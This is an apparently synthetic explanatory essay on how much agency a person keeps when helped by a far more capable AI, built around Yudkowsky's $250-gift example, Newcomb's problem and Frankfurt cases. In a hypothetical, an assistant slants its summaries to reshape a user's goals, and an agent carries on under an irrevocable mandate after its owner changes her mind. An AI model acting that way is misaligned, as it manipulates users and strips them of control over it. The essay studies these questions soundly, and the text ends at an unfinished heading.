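# How much agency a person keeps when a more capable helper assists them

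## What does it mean to be helped by a much more capable agent?

Help is action that one agent takes for the benefit of another. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on goals, such as a person, a firm, or a computer program that books flights. Most help is between people of roughly similar ability, and the person being helped continues to run their own life. Philosophers and computer scientists have begun to ask what happens when the helper is much more capable, because artificial intelligence (AI) systems may become far better at predicting and arranging events than the people they serve. Such a helper could give a person everything they wanted while leaving them very little to decide.

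### Steering, help and slack

In *Free to Optimize*, an early statement of the problem, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) defines optimization as the ability to "squeeze the future into regions high in your preference ordering", where a preference ordering ranks possible outcomes from best to worst. A plainer word for this is steering. Someone who saves for a house or turns down a job is steering, and a person's steering capacity is their ability to bring about the outcomes they prefer through their own choices.

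Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later distinguished steering from prediction in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book on AI risk. Good predictors with the same information tend to agree because they are predicting the same world, but two agents who steer well may pursue quite different goals, since skill at steering doesn't determine the goal. The supplement's example of good steering is Stockfish, a chess program that reaches checkmate whatever clever moves its human opponent finds. The example also applies to helpers. If a program that strong tried to let a child win, it could lose to a great many different sequences of moves, and the child's choice among them would make no difference to the result.

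On Yudkowsky's account, a second agent helps a first by steering the same future in roughly the same direction. Human helpers cannot foresee every link between an act and its result, and they leave unused some links that the person they are helping could have found alone. Yudkowsky calls what they leave "slack". A father who helps his daughter find a job can read her applications and telephone a friend in the trade. He cannot work out what each interviewer will ask, or which remark over lunch will win her an ally, so she still steers that part of her future herself.

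The father leaves this slack because of what he doesn't know, whatever his views on independence. A helper who could foresee the interview and the lunch would leave slack only by choosing to. One way to do so, which Yudkowsky tentatively proposes, is to improve the general rules people live under and then not interfere. Residual agency is the part of a person's steering capacity that remains once the helper's behaviour is taken into account.

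All this extrapolates from ordinary help, since nobody has yet lived with a helper far more capable than them in every respect. Present AI systems mostly leave the final goal to people. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) gives the example of a driverless taxi, where the passenger names the destination and the car works out how to get there. An AI agent decides more in the paper's cinema example, where someone asks it to find and buy a ticket for a certain evening. The agent picks the film using the listings, the reviews and what it has learned about the person's taste, then pays. A system can also steer people within a narrow area without having great general ability. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) points to the fairly simple algorithms behind social media feeds, which lead people to scroll when they hadn't meant to.

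### Parents and children

The nearest familiar case of help across a wide gap in ability is raising a child. The psychologist Alison Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, calls care "intrinsically asymmetrical" because the carer has capacities or resources that the other person lacks. She describes a parent's job as taking a creature that cannot make its own decisions and turning it into one that can. Slaughter (2023), in a reply to Gopnik, infers that good care must make as much room as possible for autonomy because the other person is so dependent. Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Computational Principles of Caregiving*, mathematically models caring actions as those that maximise how well things go for the cared-for person later, when they have to act alone.

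The comparison fails in two ways. First, parents are not very far ahead of their children. Yudkowsky observes that they are still human and can neither predict the future nor manipulate a child in any fine-grained way, so children get some freedom from their parents' limits as well as from their parents' good sense. Second, the gap between parent and child closes. Kleiman-Weiner's model requires the child to take over at some point. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, holds that true care includes empowering people to do without it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) allows that the child may eventually know more than the mother did. If a helper stays ahead permanently, the handover never happens. A commenter on the forum discussion *Should we align AI with maternal instinct?* objects that even a healthy AI "mother" would keep humanity in the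 position of a child for the rest of its history.

Some human care continues without a handover, as in Gopnik's example of a husband looking after a wife with Alzheimer's disease. But she needs help because she has lost capacities, whereas a person with a very capable AI helper may be a competent adult who is just less capable than the AI.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose proposal these arguments concern, is more hopeful. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports his claim that a mother controlled by her baby is the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. A baby can get its mother to act by crying, but it cannot choose among futures it cannot picture, and it cannot replace her. Hinton seems to accept this last limit. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender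 roles*, quotes him as saying that "an assistant is someone you can fire" and "you can't fire your mother". Boran also reports that Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, objected and called instead for AI that preserves human dignity and human agency. Much of this disagreement is about what control, or agency, means.

### Four things that can be left over

Chai and Railton advise against ranking agents on a single scale. They describe agency as a profile of capacities, among them planning, learning and acting without outside control, each of which an agent can have to a greater or lesser degree. Residual agency needs similar handling, since the phrase can refer to at least four things:

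- dependence: the outcome depends on the person's choices;
- reach: the person could attain whatever goal they might come to hold;
- ownership: the goals are the person's own;
- control: the person can stop or redirect the helper.

A person can keep some of these and lose others. For example, Amina gives an AI assistant access to her salary, bills and savings, and asks it to plan her finances.

Suppose Amina wants $40,000 for a deposit on a flat within five years, and the assistant makes sure she gets it. When she eats out a lot, it finds savings on her insurance and energy bills, and when she is frugal, it stops looking, so the deposit arrives on time either way. Amina picked the target and can cancel the service whenever she likes, so she has ownership and control. But her thrift has no effect on the deposit, and the only choice of hers that still could is cancelling the service.

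That judgement rests on a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Here the statement is that Amina would have had the same deposit if she had spent more. A list of the assistant's actual payments is not enough to establish this, because it does not show what the assistant would have done in other circumstances. Two assistants could produce identical bank statements for ten years even though one would have let Amina empty her account on a whim and the other would have blocked the transfer. To know whether the statement is true, one has to know the assistant's policy, the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, including situations that never arise. The term is standard in machine learning, where, as Christian explains, a program typically learns its policy by trial and error. People have policies too. Someone who would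 never lend money to relatives has a policy about it even if no relative ever asks.

A different assistant locks most of her money into a pension that she cannot touch until she is 67 and leaves the rest to her. Each dollar she saves from the rest still adds a dollar to her account, so dependence is intact there, but her reach has shrunk. If she wants to open a bakery at forty, she can't, and if she never wants one, she may not notice the loss. E. M. Forster imagined an extreme form of this in his 1909 story "The Machine Stops", which Christian discusses at length. The people in the story live alone in small rooms and look up in a book which button to press for each need. The buttons work, but people can hope to get only what the Machine provides. One character complains that they built it to do their will and can no longer make it do so.

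A third assistant obeys every instruction and keeps every option open, but its monthly summaries emphasize the pleasures of early retirement, and after some years Amina wants that above all else. She has dependence, reach and control, but it is doubtful whether the goal is hers. Something milder may already happen to people who use AI with care. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says that AI has in many ways increased his agency, since he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to manage. He also sets out his own ideas before he consults a model, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. This is one man's impression of himself, and he adds that his field has had no way to assess how a new model affects human agency.

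Finally, Amina might write the goals herself but sign a mandate she cannot revoke, so that when she changes her mind two years later, the assistant carries on. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) bases its definition of autonomy on cases like this one. It counts an AI agent as autonomous when nobody retains authority over how it pursues its goals, even if its owner wrote them. Under that definition, the ability to shut the agent down is not in itself authority over its behaviour. If that is all Amina can do, she can end the help but cannot correct its course. A veto over individual items may not give her much control either. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that keeping the final choice over whether to use something an AI system has produced does not by itself establish control over the action it carries out. Amina could approve a plan every month and still be unable to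 change the direction that all the plans follow.

Designers who want to protect agency therefore need to check several things. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes separate tests for control over goals and decisions, for informed choice, and for whether people keep their skills after long use. Formal measures of residual agency tend to capture one of the four senses better than the others.

### Good intentions and good results

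None of the four senses depends on whether the helper means well. A bank that doesn't care about its customers still leaves them plenty of agency if it publishes fixed terms and sticks to them, while a devoted helper can leave a person with almost none.

Whether help leaves a person better off is a separate question from how much agency they keep. Christian points out that a system that infers what people want from what they do, and then helps them get it, would enable a compulsive gambler. If Amina gambles compulsively, an assistant that refuses to send her money to a betting site takes a choice away from her but may save her home. Christian lists several grounds on which a carer might refuse: the carer's own preferences, the likely gratitude of the person's future self, the person's higher purposes, or some objective idea of what is good for them. The future self and the higher purposes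 at least appeal to the person's own goals. Even so, they are reasons to think that the refusal benefits Amina, and she could benefit from it without having steered the outcome.

### Why anyone would want to keep steering

One practical reason for Amina to keep steering is that she knows things about her own wishes that the assistant has to guess, so she can correct its mistakes as long as she can overrule it. Steering is valuable here as a means, and becomes less valuable as the helper improves. Someone who cared about steering only for this reason would have no reason to keep doing it once the helper was reliable enough.

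Some people value agency for its own sake. Yudkowsky argues that people may have preferences about the world as well as about their own states of mind. A person can want to actually steer their life, and would object to a convincing illusion of doing so for much the same reason they would object to a lover who turned out to be a puppet.

A third argument starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning about human "enfeeblement", the gradual loss of the know-how people need to maintain their civilization. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks the loss of engagement would be deeper. In his view, people form their values as they put a vague concern into words or commit to a project that might fail, so a helper cannot simply read off a finished set of values and satisfy them. A system that always preselects the best option removes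 these occasions for forming values. If he is right, a helper that took over people's decisions would eventually have fewer real preferences to serve. Rousse supports the claim with philosophical argument and examples, and how far it holds remains an open empirical question.

A person can also place no value on steering at all. Almost everyone takes this view sometimes. Yudkowsky, for example, says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he would not care whether he or an AI found the cure. A more general version starts from the idea that only experience matters to how well a life goes. Anyone who believes this has no reason to mind if outcomes stop depending on their choices, provided that life feels the same. The philosopher Toby Ord raised a related question in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. He asked whether two people in identical brain states could really be having different amounts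 of fun, given that most people use the word for a property of experience. Yudkowsky replied that he was describing what is worth having, which can differ even when the brain states are the same. Ord's question was partly about the word, and he did not say that experience is all that counts.

Survey evidence suggests that people's attitudes to delegation vary with the task. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI before about 45 possible uses of AI agents, from booking travel to personal finance. Respondents were more willing to hand over travel and communication than physical or mental health. They tended to want more automation if they trusted the agent more or expected it to save them money, and less if they feared that automation would make the activity less fulfilling. In their written answers, many were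 happy for an AI agent to do much of the work as long as a person stayed involved, supervised it or kept the final decision. These answers suggest that people consider more than the result when they decide what to delegate, but they are stated preferences about imagined scenarios and cannot settle whether steering is worth having for its own sake.

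## When does the outcome still depend on the person's own choices?

The outcome depends on the person's choices if it would have been different had they chosen differently. This part of residual agency is hard to check because it requires deciding what else to keep the same, especially when a helper has already acted on a forecast of the person's behaviour. *Free to Optimize* contains an example, about a gift of $250, in which the answer depends entirely on what is kept the same.

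### A gift of $250

An extremely powerful AI studies a person's mind and circumstances and forecasts that she will earn $999,750 if it leaves her alone. The AI wants her to have at least $1,000,000. It gives her $250 and then leaves her alone, and she earns $999,750, just as she would have without the AI's help. How much of the million is her own doing?

Yudkowsky answers with an argument between two views. One is based on who contributed each dollar, so she made 99.975% of the money and the AI made 0.025%. The other is based on what the AI would have done in other circumstances. If she had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen this and given her the whole $1,000,000. On this view, her attempt to steer her own wealth was an illusion, because she would have had a million dollars either way.

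A defender of the ledger view can reply that the money did depend on her work. The AI gave her $250 and left, and if she had then stayed in bed, she would have had only $250. A defender of the policy view answers that an AI able to foresee her staying in bed would have given her more. Both can be right, because the first defender holds the AI's transfer fixed and varies only her work, while the second holds fixed the rule by which the AI decides on transfers, so the transfer varies with her work.

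The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The predictor fills the boxes before the player chooses. Two-boxers reason that the contents can no longer change, so taking both boxes gains them an extra $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds. One-boxers reason that people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Like the money in the opaque box, the AI's gift is there before the person acts, but its size depends on a forecast of how she will act. Yudkowsky's speaker for the policy view is a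 one-boxer and defends the view in those terms.

Two-boxers can also accept the policy view of help. They agree that the predictor would have filled the box differently for a different sort of player, but deny that this is a reason to give up the $1,000. Changing the timing also removes the puzzle. Suppose the AI forecasts nothing, waits until the end of the person's career, and then pays whatever is missing from a million. Idleness would then cause a larger payment in the ordinary way, and both sides of the Newcomb dispute would have to agree that her final sum didn't depend on how much she had earned below that level. The forecasting AI differs only in making the payment in advance, based on a prediction.

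One comment under the essay points out that to imagine the person deciding not to work, a defender of the policy view has to change the past as well as the future, since the gift would have been different. It isn't obvious whose picture of the world should determine what else changes. This is less of a problem when the helper's policy is known, because anyone who has the AI's rule can look up what it gives to a person who will earn nothing.

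The ledger view is still a good way to measure how large the help was. Another commenter proposes comparing what the person made with what she would have made if the AI had not existed. She would have made $999,750, so the AI helped by $250. But this difference doesn't measure how much she steered the outcome.

### Five kinds of help

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the defender of the ledger view asks sarcastically whether a more generous AI would really have interfered less than the one that gave the person $250. This AI also ensures that she has at least a million dollars, but it does so by giving her a flat $1,000,000 and leaving her to earn the rest, so she ends up with $1,999,750. The reply, after a moment's thought, is yes, because every dollar she earned increased her total by a dollar: "The second AI helped you more, but it constrained your destiny less."

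Simple functions can make this comparison exact. The illustration below covers Yudkowsky's two cases and others he doesn't discuss. Let *e* be the amount the person earns. Each helper's policy turns *e* into a final sum.

| Policy | Final sum | If she earns $0 | If she earns $999,750 | Helper's gift when she earns $999,750 | What one more earned dollar adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | e | $0 | $999,750 | $0 | $1 |
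| Accurate top-up | 1,000,000 for every e below that sum | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $250 | $0 |
| Flat gift | 1,000,000 + e | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1 |
| Floor F of $100,000 | max(e, F) | $100,000 | $999,750 | $0 | $0 below the floor, $1 above it |
| Partial correction, with k = ½ and T = $1,000,000 | e + k(T − e) | $500,000 | $999,875 | $125 | $0.50 |
| Doubling | 2e | $0 | $1,999,500 | $999,750 | $2 |

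Under the top-up, each dollar she adds reduces the gift by a dollar, so the final sum stays the same. The top-up is a floor set at $1,000,000. How far a floor stops the outcome from depending on a person's choices is determined by how high it is compared with what the person could earn. A $100,000 floor removes that dependence only for someone earning less than that, while a $1,000,000 floor removes it across almost everything this person could have done.

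A helper that makes a partial correction closes a fraction *k* of the gap between a person's earnings *e* and a target *T*. She ends up with *kT* + (1 − *k*)*e*, the same as if she received a fixed gift of *kT* and paid a levy of *k* on each dollar she earned. If *k* is 0, she gets no help, and if *k* is 1, she ends up with *T* whatever she earns. In between, each extra dollar she earns adds 1 − *k* dollars to her total. Welfare systems that withdraw benefits gradually as people earn more work in roughly this way. An unconditional income, which one of Yudkowsky's commenters recommends, is a flat gift.

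Unlike the other policies, doubling makes the outcome depend on the person more than it would without help. She still gets nothing if she earns nothing. A tool that makes each hour of work more productive has a similar effect, as does an employer's matching of pension contributions.

How much a helper gives is therefore separate from how much it reduces the outcome's dependence on the person's choices. In the table, a gift of $250 comes with a complete loss of dependence, while a gift of $1,000,000 comes with no loss. The helper that doubles her earnings gives her almost as much as the flat gift and increases dependence. The helper that provides the floor gives nothing to a person with these earnings, but it removes every outcome below $100,000 from the range she could have brought about.

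As with Amina's assistants, the same payment can come from different policies. The speaker for the ledger view asks about an AI that gives the person $1,000,000 because it wants them to end up with exactly $1,999,750. The speaker for the policy view accepts that the person's work then makes no difference to the total, because this AI would have made up any shortfall.

The table also shows dependence for only one outcome, the final number of dollars. Both the flat gift and the top-up guarantee that she becomes a millionaire, so the flat gift gives her no more say over that than the top-up does. Even with the top-up, though, her choices still largely shape the kind of life she leads. As a commenter observes, a person who pursues wealth gets little from the AI and goes on to earn a fortune, while one who does nothing is given a fortune and stays idle. The two have the same amount of money but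 lead very different lives. Anyone who claims that a helper has taken away a person's control needs to specify which outcome no longer depends on that person's choices, and whether the person cares about it.

Her earnings also still affect the outcome if the AI forecasts them imperfectly. Suppose the AI pays her the difference between a million and the earnings it expects, *ê*. Her final sum is then 1,000,000 + (*e* − *ê*), which depends only on how far her earnings differ from the forecast. If the AI foresees 90 cents of every extra dollar she earns, each extra dollar leaves her 10 cents better off. Human helpers leave this kind of slack because they lack foresight. An AI that forecast perfectly but chose to correct only 90% of the gap would leave her the same 10 cents.

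### Does it matter how the helper reasons?

The defender of the ledger view is alarmed that the value of the person's life seems to depend on the exact algorithm the AI ran, even when neither the AI's action nor the result changes. The person apparently doesn't mind a gift of $250 from an AI that could afford no more, or from one that predicted her future in less detail, but she minds the same gift from an AI that worked out the exact shortfall. The defender asks how a well-meaning AI is supposed to help someone who has preferences about its private reasoning.

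Yudkowsky partly accepts the charge. He replies that people sometimes care about how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself, and that an AI that wants to help should respect that even if it makes the job harder. He adds that an AI with a different algorithm would probably not have handed over exactly $250.

A commenter asks whether it would be clearer to say that her preference is about what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less hard. On this account, she doesn't care about the AI's reasoning in itself, so two AIs that reason differently but follow the same policy leave her in the same position. A further comment refines this with the question of whether the difference between the outcomes would be "commensurate" with the difference in her actions. This is close to the last column of the table. It also rules out a case that mere dependence would allow, in which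 a year of extra work earns her one more cent.

The commenter's answer removes most of the strangeness, because people already care about what others would do, even if they never do it. A tenant whose landlord would evict her for complaining is worse off than one whose landlord would fix the boiler, even if neither tenant ever complains. People wouldn't say that the first tenant's fear makes her happiness depend on the details of how her landlord thinks.

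Another objection in the thread is that someone who cares so little about how she became wealthy that she would accept the money as a gift is unlikely to care much about how the AI decided on the amount. This objection works against anyone who values only the money. But the person in the example is supposed to value having made a difference by her own efforts, so the AI's policy matters to her because it determines whether she did.

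An AI's reasoning still matters when the AI is complicated, because how it makes decisions may be the only evidence of what it would do in cases that never occur. A person might reasonably want to inspect that process to learn the AI's policy.

### Does physics already settle the matter?

Even if the laws of physics and the past state of the world fix everything that happens, her earnings can still depend on her choices, so there is a dependence for the AI to remove. *Free to Optimize* argues that she is part of physics, and her deliberation is one of the physical processes that bring about the future. Physics therefore has to determine her future for her to determine it. The past fixes her earnings through her deliberation, but an AI that looks over the alternatives before she does and selects the outcome settles them before she can choose.

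Many philosophers would accept the first half of this reply. Compatibilists hold that people can act freely in a deterministic world, and "if she had worked less, she would have earned less" can be true in such a world. But the second half needs qualifying, because a forecast alone does not stop the outcome from depending on her choices. If the AI knows exactly what she will earn and leaves her alone, her final sum is *e*, as in the first row of the table. The problem arises when the AI uses its forecast to offset her earnings.

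In his essay *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, Vladimir Nesov argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) doesn't make human decisions unnecessary any more than the laws of physics do, because both raise the same old puzzle about free will. In his view, a person can keep her influence over her actions even if something else foresees them or carries them out for her. He also asks which decisions count as legitimately hers when the AI could reshape her.

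Nesov is writing about agency over *actions*, and the comparison with physics works well there. The person with the top-up has as much control over her working day as she ever had, but her working day no longer affects her final sum. Physics differs from the AI here because an AI with a top-up policy adjusts to keep her sum the same however she works, while gravity does not adjust to keep a climber at the same height whichever way she steps.

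A 2022 online discussion, *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, shows how easily predicting people's choices gets confused with controlling the outcome. The opening post argues that if an AI can predict people better than they can predict themselves, and can bring about whatever outcome it wants, any control they seem to have must be an illusion. One reply answers that even an AI that can predict exactly what someone will decide need not act to produce the outcomes it prefers. It describes a scale with, at one end, an AI that cares very slightly whether a person sips her water at 10:04:22 or three seconds later, and arranges the world so that she sips at the better moment. At the other end is an AI with no preferences about the world beyond some narrow task. How much the outcome depends on the person's choices is a matter of how much slack the AI's preferences have, meaning how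 many outcomes they leave open.

Another participant imagines an AI that deliberately limits its ability to predict people, out of respect for those who dislike having their choices foreseen. If the helper relies on forecasts, this limit would make her final sum depend partly on her choices again, since the sum would reflect whatever the AI failed to predict. The limit would make no difference if the helper waits and pays the shortfall afterwards. Limiting how much the helper responds to her choices works in both cases, and doesn't require the helper to know less.

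### The helper who never steps in

The floor in the table gave nothing to someone earning $999,750. Philosophers have argued for decades about similar cases, in which someone stands ready to intervene but never needs to. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt imagined a man called Black who wants another man, Jones, to perform a certain action. If Black sees that Jones is about to decide otherwise, he will make sure that Jones decides to do it. Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but it seems wrong to excuse him for that reason, since Black played no part in what he did. Frankfurt concluded that people can be morally responsible for what they do even when they had no alternative.

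In a version with a helper, an AI resolves to top the person up to $990,000 if she falls short. She earns $999,750 without it, so the AI pays nothing. Frankfurt's reasoning suggests that the money is entirely her achievement. On the policy view, no choice of hers could have left her with less than $990,000. Both can be true, because credit for what happened is different from the power to have made something else happen. A helper that never steps in can leave her credit intact while removing most of that power. She keeps some of it, because she could still have earned more than she did.

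In *Ability and Responsibility* (1978), a reply to Frankfurt, Peter van Inwagen distinguished a particular event, with its actual causes, from a general state of affairs that could have come about in many ways. He argued that people are responsible for a state of affairs only if they could have prevented it. In the example, the person could have prevented the particular history in which she earned $999,750 at her own desk, but not the state of affairs in which she has at least $990,000. The ledger and policy views disagree partly about which of these "the outcome" means.

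David Widerker (1995), in *Libertarianism and Frankfurt's Attack on the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, asked how Black knows when to intervene. If an earlier sign guarantees what Jones will decide, the example assumes a kind of determinism that Frankfurt's opponents already think is incompatible with freedom. Otherwise, Jones can still decide differently before Black reacts. This is a serious problem for interveners who control decisions. A helper that controls results avoids it, because it can let the person decide whatever she likes and correct the bank balance afterwards. It is therefore easier to stop an outcome from depending on a person's choice than to make the choice itself unfree, since the helper doesn't need to know in advance what she will decide.

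In *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) proposed that responsibility requires guidance control. Roughly, the action must come from the agent's own way of deciding, and that way of deciding must respond to reasons. To test for it, they hold fixed the process that actually operated and leave out the intervener, who did nothing. They contrast guidance control with regulative control, which includes the power to do otherwise. By their standard, the person guided her own career. But steering capacity is closer to regulative control, because she steers her wealth only if different choices would have changed it.

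A commenter in Yudkowsky's thread describes a case that resembles Frankfurt's. Someone sets up a hidden machine that will shoot a voter if he votes the wrong way in a tie-break. He votes the right way and never learns of the machine. The commenter assumes that whoever built it has committed a serious crime, although nothing happened to the voter. Unlike Jones, this voter could have chosen otherwise, and his vote would have counted, though he would have been killed for it. The outcome therefore still depended on his choice, but the case supports judging agents by what they would have done, which is all that the policy view requires.

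### Improved rules and no meddling

If the trouble comes from a helper adjusting its actions to each person, one remedy is to forbid such adjustments. Yudkowsky suggests that a very capable helper might instead give the world better rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use, and then stop intervening. He observes that people don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes. They know that gravity applies without exception, so they learn how it works and build around it. His earlier post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, describes a superintelligence that sets up the better rules, fades into the background and vanishes once nobody needs it.

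His model is the legal doctrine of *stare decisis*, under which courts follow earlier decisions. It first struck him as absurd, since later judges should know more than earlier ones, and no engineer would treat an old design as binding. He changed his mind when he learned the usual justification, which is that law has to be predictable so that people can sign contracts and plan their conduct knowing the legal consequences. A judge who reached the best result in each case would make it harder for everyone else to pursue good results. A commenter adds that precedent also improves the rules themselves, because judges who know that a decision will bind later courts have a reason to look past the parties in front of them. For example, they have a reason to make a careless driver pay the man he ran over, even if the driver is likeable and the man is loathsome.

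To steer an outcome, a person must be able to predict how her choices affect it. If a helper's policy makes her final sum vary a great deal with her choices, but in ways she could never work out, she can't steer it. A commenter discussing welfare payments wants this kind of predictability. He is "about 99% certain" that he would prefer a fixed entitlement of so many dollars for so many weeks to an official who decides what he deserves, or who withholds money to keep him from lazing around the house. *The Technology of Liberalism* argues that stable rules and free choice produce good results because people can act on local information that no central authority has. This argument weakens as the helper comes to know more about people's circumstances than they do, which is the situation Yudkowsky has in mind.

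Stability is not enough, however. The rule "Everyone whose earnings fall short of a million dollars will receive the difference" is stable, uniform and easy to understand, but it is also the accurate top-up. The remedy therefore has to restrict what the rules contain as well as how the helper applies them, so that better or worse choices still lead to better or worse results. Yudkowsky seems to intend this when he says that people should be able to manipulate the rules and improve their own futures, but the comparison with gravity and precedent does not guarantee it.

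#### Could anyone understand the rules?

Gravity follows a short equation, but the improvements people would want, such as a world in which accidents rarely kill, involve complicated everyday categories like "accident". A commenter argues that rules of this kind might be so intricate that applying them would take something like a mind. People would then live under an alien intelligence that is hard to predict because it doesn't behave like a person. They might cope better with one that at least seemed human, since people are good at anticipating other people.

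Yudkowsky replies that only the finished rules have to be comprehensible, even if the process that produced them is obscure. A helper that understands people well can treat human comprehension as a design requirement. He notes that human judges' decisions are very complex in absolute terms but look simple to other humans, who can predict them by thinking in a similar way.

Good intentions about simplicity tend not to last in actual legal systems, which he says fail his test badly. He would like a constitutional requirement that one person be able to read all of the law in a month, with time for breaks and a full night's sleep. When a commenter claims that a good tax code would fit on about a page, another replies that the Earned Income Tax Credit, a single popular American provision, already takes up several. If the legislature doesn't define income or a charity, the courts have to.

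*Just Make a New Rule!*, a 2025 essay on rules among humans, is more optimistic. It argues that rules needn't capture everything a society values, because people express their values in how they live, and rules only have to stop them from getting in each other's way. When the United States banned lead paint in 1978, manufacturers did not look for other ways to get lead into homes. Some kept using mercury until it was banned in 1991, then stopped. Lawmakers can therefore start with imperfect rules and fix them. Commenters object that every added rule takes effort to learn and interacts with the others, and that it is hard to make a rule clear, concise and comprehensive at once. A forum moderator who bans one insult will soon have to ban another, and may end up banning the word "child". If he bans "insults" in general instead, he has to judge each case himself.

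A superhuman helper could presumably write better rules than a forum moderator, though it would still have to choose between rules that cover more cases and rules that are easier to understand. How long the rules stay in force matters as much as how well they are written, because if the helper amends them whenever it dislikes a result, people are again subject to case-by-case intervention, only with a short delay.

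#### Choosing rules or choosing results?

A helper capable of designing a better world could probably foresee what people would do in it, so in choosing the world's rules it would also be choosing among possible histories. One of Yudkowsky's commenters worries that the AI would still determine everything unless the environment were so simple that people could outperform the AI. Another wants "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme" that the AI has devised.

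Part of this worry repeats the determinism objection, and the same answer applies. A helper that foresees a rule's results, but did not choose the rule to produce them, leaves people's choices as effective as before. The problem is serious when the helper has a target in mind. Suppose it wants one person to end up with $1,999,750, foresees that she will earn $999,750, and announces a permanent flat gift of $1,000,000. Under the announced rule, each dollar she earns adds a dollar to her total. But if she had been going to earn less, the helper would have announced a larger gift, so the flat gift is really a top-up to the target. We can detect this by asking how the helper would have chosen the rule for a different person.

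Yudkowsky's later summary of his position, *31 Laws of Fun*, adds the condition that the rules should be the same for everyone. Extending the illustration shows why this matters. Suppose a helper must give the same gift to each of *n* people. To bring their *average* final sum to *T*, it sets the gift at *T* minus their average earnings. If one person earns an extra dollar, average earnings rise by 1/*n* of a dollar and everyone's gift falls by that amount, so she keeps 1 − 1/*n* of the dollar. She keeps nothing when *n* is 1, but practically all of it when *n* is a million. In a group that large, the helper's aim barely limits how much her own choices affect what she ends up with.

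It still completely controls the group's average, which comes to *T* whatever the million people do, even if they act together. Each person can change only their own share of a fixed total. People who care about the direction of their society as well as their own place in it would have reason to object.

The protection also fails if the helper can write sufficiently detailed rules. A rule that grants special terms to anyone born in a certain village at a certain minute is general in form but applies to only one person. With as many adjustable clauses as there are people, a helper could choose a separate outcome for each of them. In Yudkowsky's proposal, simplicity lets people understand the rules and also leaves the helper too few adjustable clauses to arrange individual lives.

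A broader version of the objection is that choosing not to control people is itself a way of controlling them. In a reply to a critic in the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky treats this as a play on words, like calling George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. On the policy view he is right, as long as the helper would hold back even when people choose something other than what it would have made them do. If the helper could stop holding back at will, there is a separate question of who is in charge.

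#### The people whom nobody rescues

A helper that never makes exceptions to its rules will sometimes let a person come to harm that it could easily have prevented. Unlike gravity, an agent that foresees a fall and keeps to its rules is partly to blame for it. One of Yudkowsky's commenters fears that people will despair if the game is too painful, and wants to be able to drop out for a rest. Another makes a similar complaint about courts, which he says have chosen to repeat their mistakes for the sake of consistency when they could have corrected them.

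Much of this harm can be prevented without making outcomes depend less on people's choices. Illness and earthquakes often strike people regardless of what they choose. If a person's final sum is her earnings minus a random loss from disease, a helper can abolish the disease and each dollar she earns will still add a dollar to that sum. She can also more easily foresee what her work will bring. Another comment suggests preventing the worst such harms, including accidental death, illness and asteroids, and then leaving people alone. The helper can write these protections into the rules beforehand, so nobody has to ask for an exception.

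Harm that follows from a person's own choices is harder to handle, because preventing it weakens the link between choice and result. *31 Laws of Fun* proposes that consequences be proportionate to mistakes, so that touching a hot stove might cause a painful blister, but glancing away for two seconds should not put anyone in a wheelchair for life. In the table's terms, this is a low floor, which removes the most terrible outcomes and leaves everything above them to the person. The same work warns that once people are strong enough to do themselves serious damage unaided, stopping them may be too much interference, though more dangerous options might have locks that are harder to open.

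Protecting one person from the worst outcomes also changes what other people can accomplish. A parent who pulls a child out of a river changes the outcome only if nobody else would have done it. Udell remarks in *David Udell's Shortform* that under a benevolent authority with godlike powers, it could be harder to be the person whose help made the difference to someone. That is a real loss to would-be rescuers, but it is a poor reason to let a child drown. When the victim did not choose the danger, the case for a rule that saves her is very strong, even if it leaves the people around her with less to do.

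The remaining victims are adults who knowingly take a risk that the rules allow, and lose. A helper could save any one of them by making an exception, and that would be kind. But if it made an exception for all of them, people would learn that the risks were not real, and their choices would no longer decide whether they came to harm. Yudkowsky does not claim to have solved this. He offers stable rules as a minimum that any better proposal should match. In the earlier post, he says he would not be allowed to build the idea directly into an AI, because programmers should not impose their personal values on everyone else. Deciding where to put the floor means judging how much harm to accept so that people's choices count, and the people who will live above it have the best claim to make that judgement.

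## How can the remaining steering capacity be measured?

In the example of the $250 gift, the amount that one more earned dollar added to the person's final sum showed how much the outcome depended on her work. This measure worked because both the work and the result were in dollars. Most choices, such as whether to study law or medicine, share no common unit with their results. Researchers who want a general measure therefore use bits, the unit of information theory, which they can calculate from a list of possible choices, a list of possible results, and the probability of each result given each choice.

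### Two buttons and a lamp

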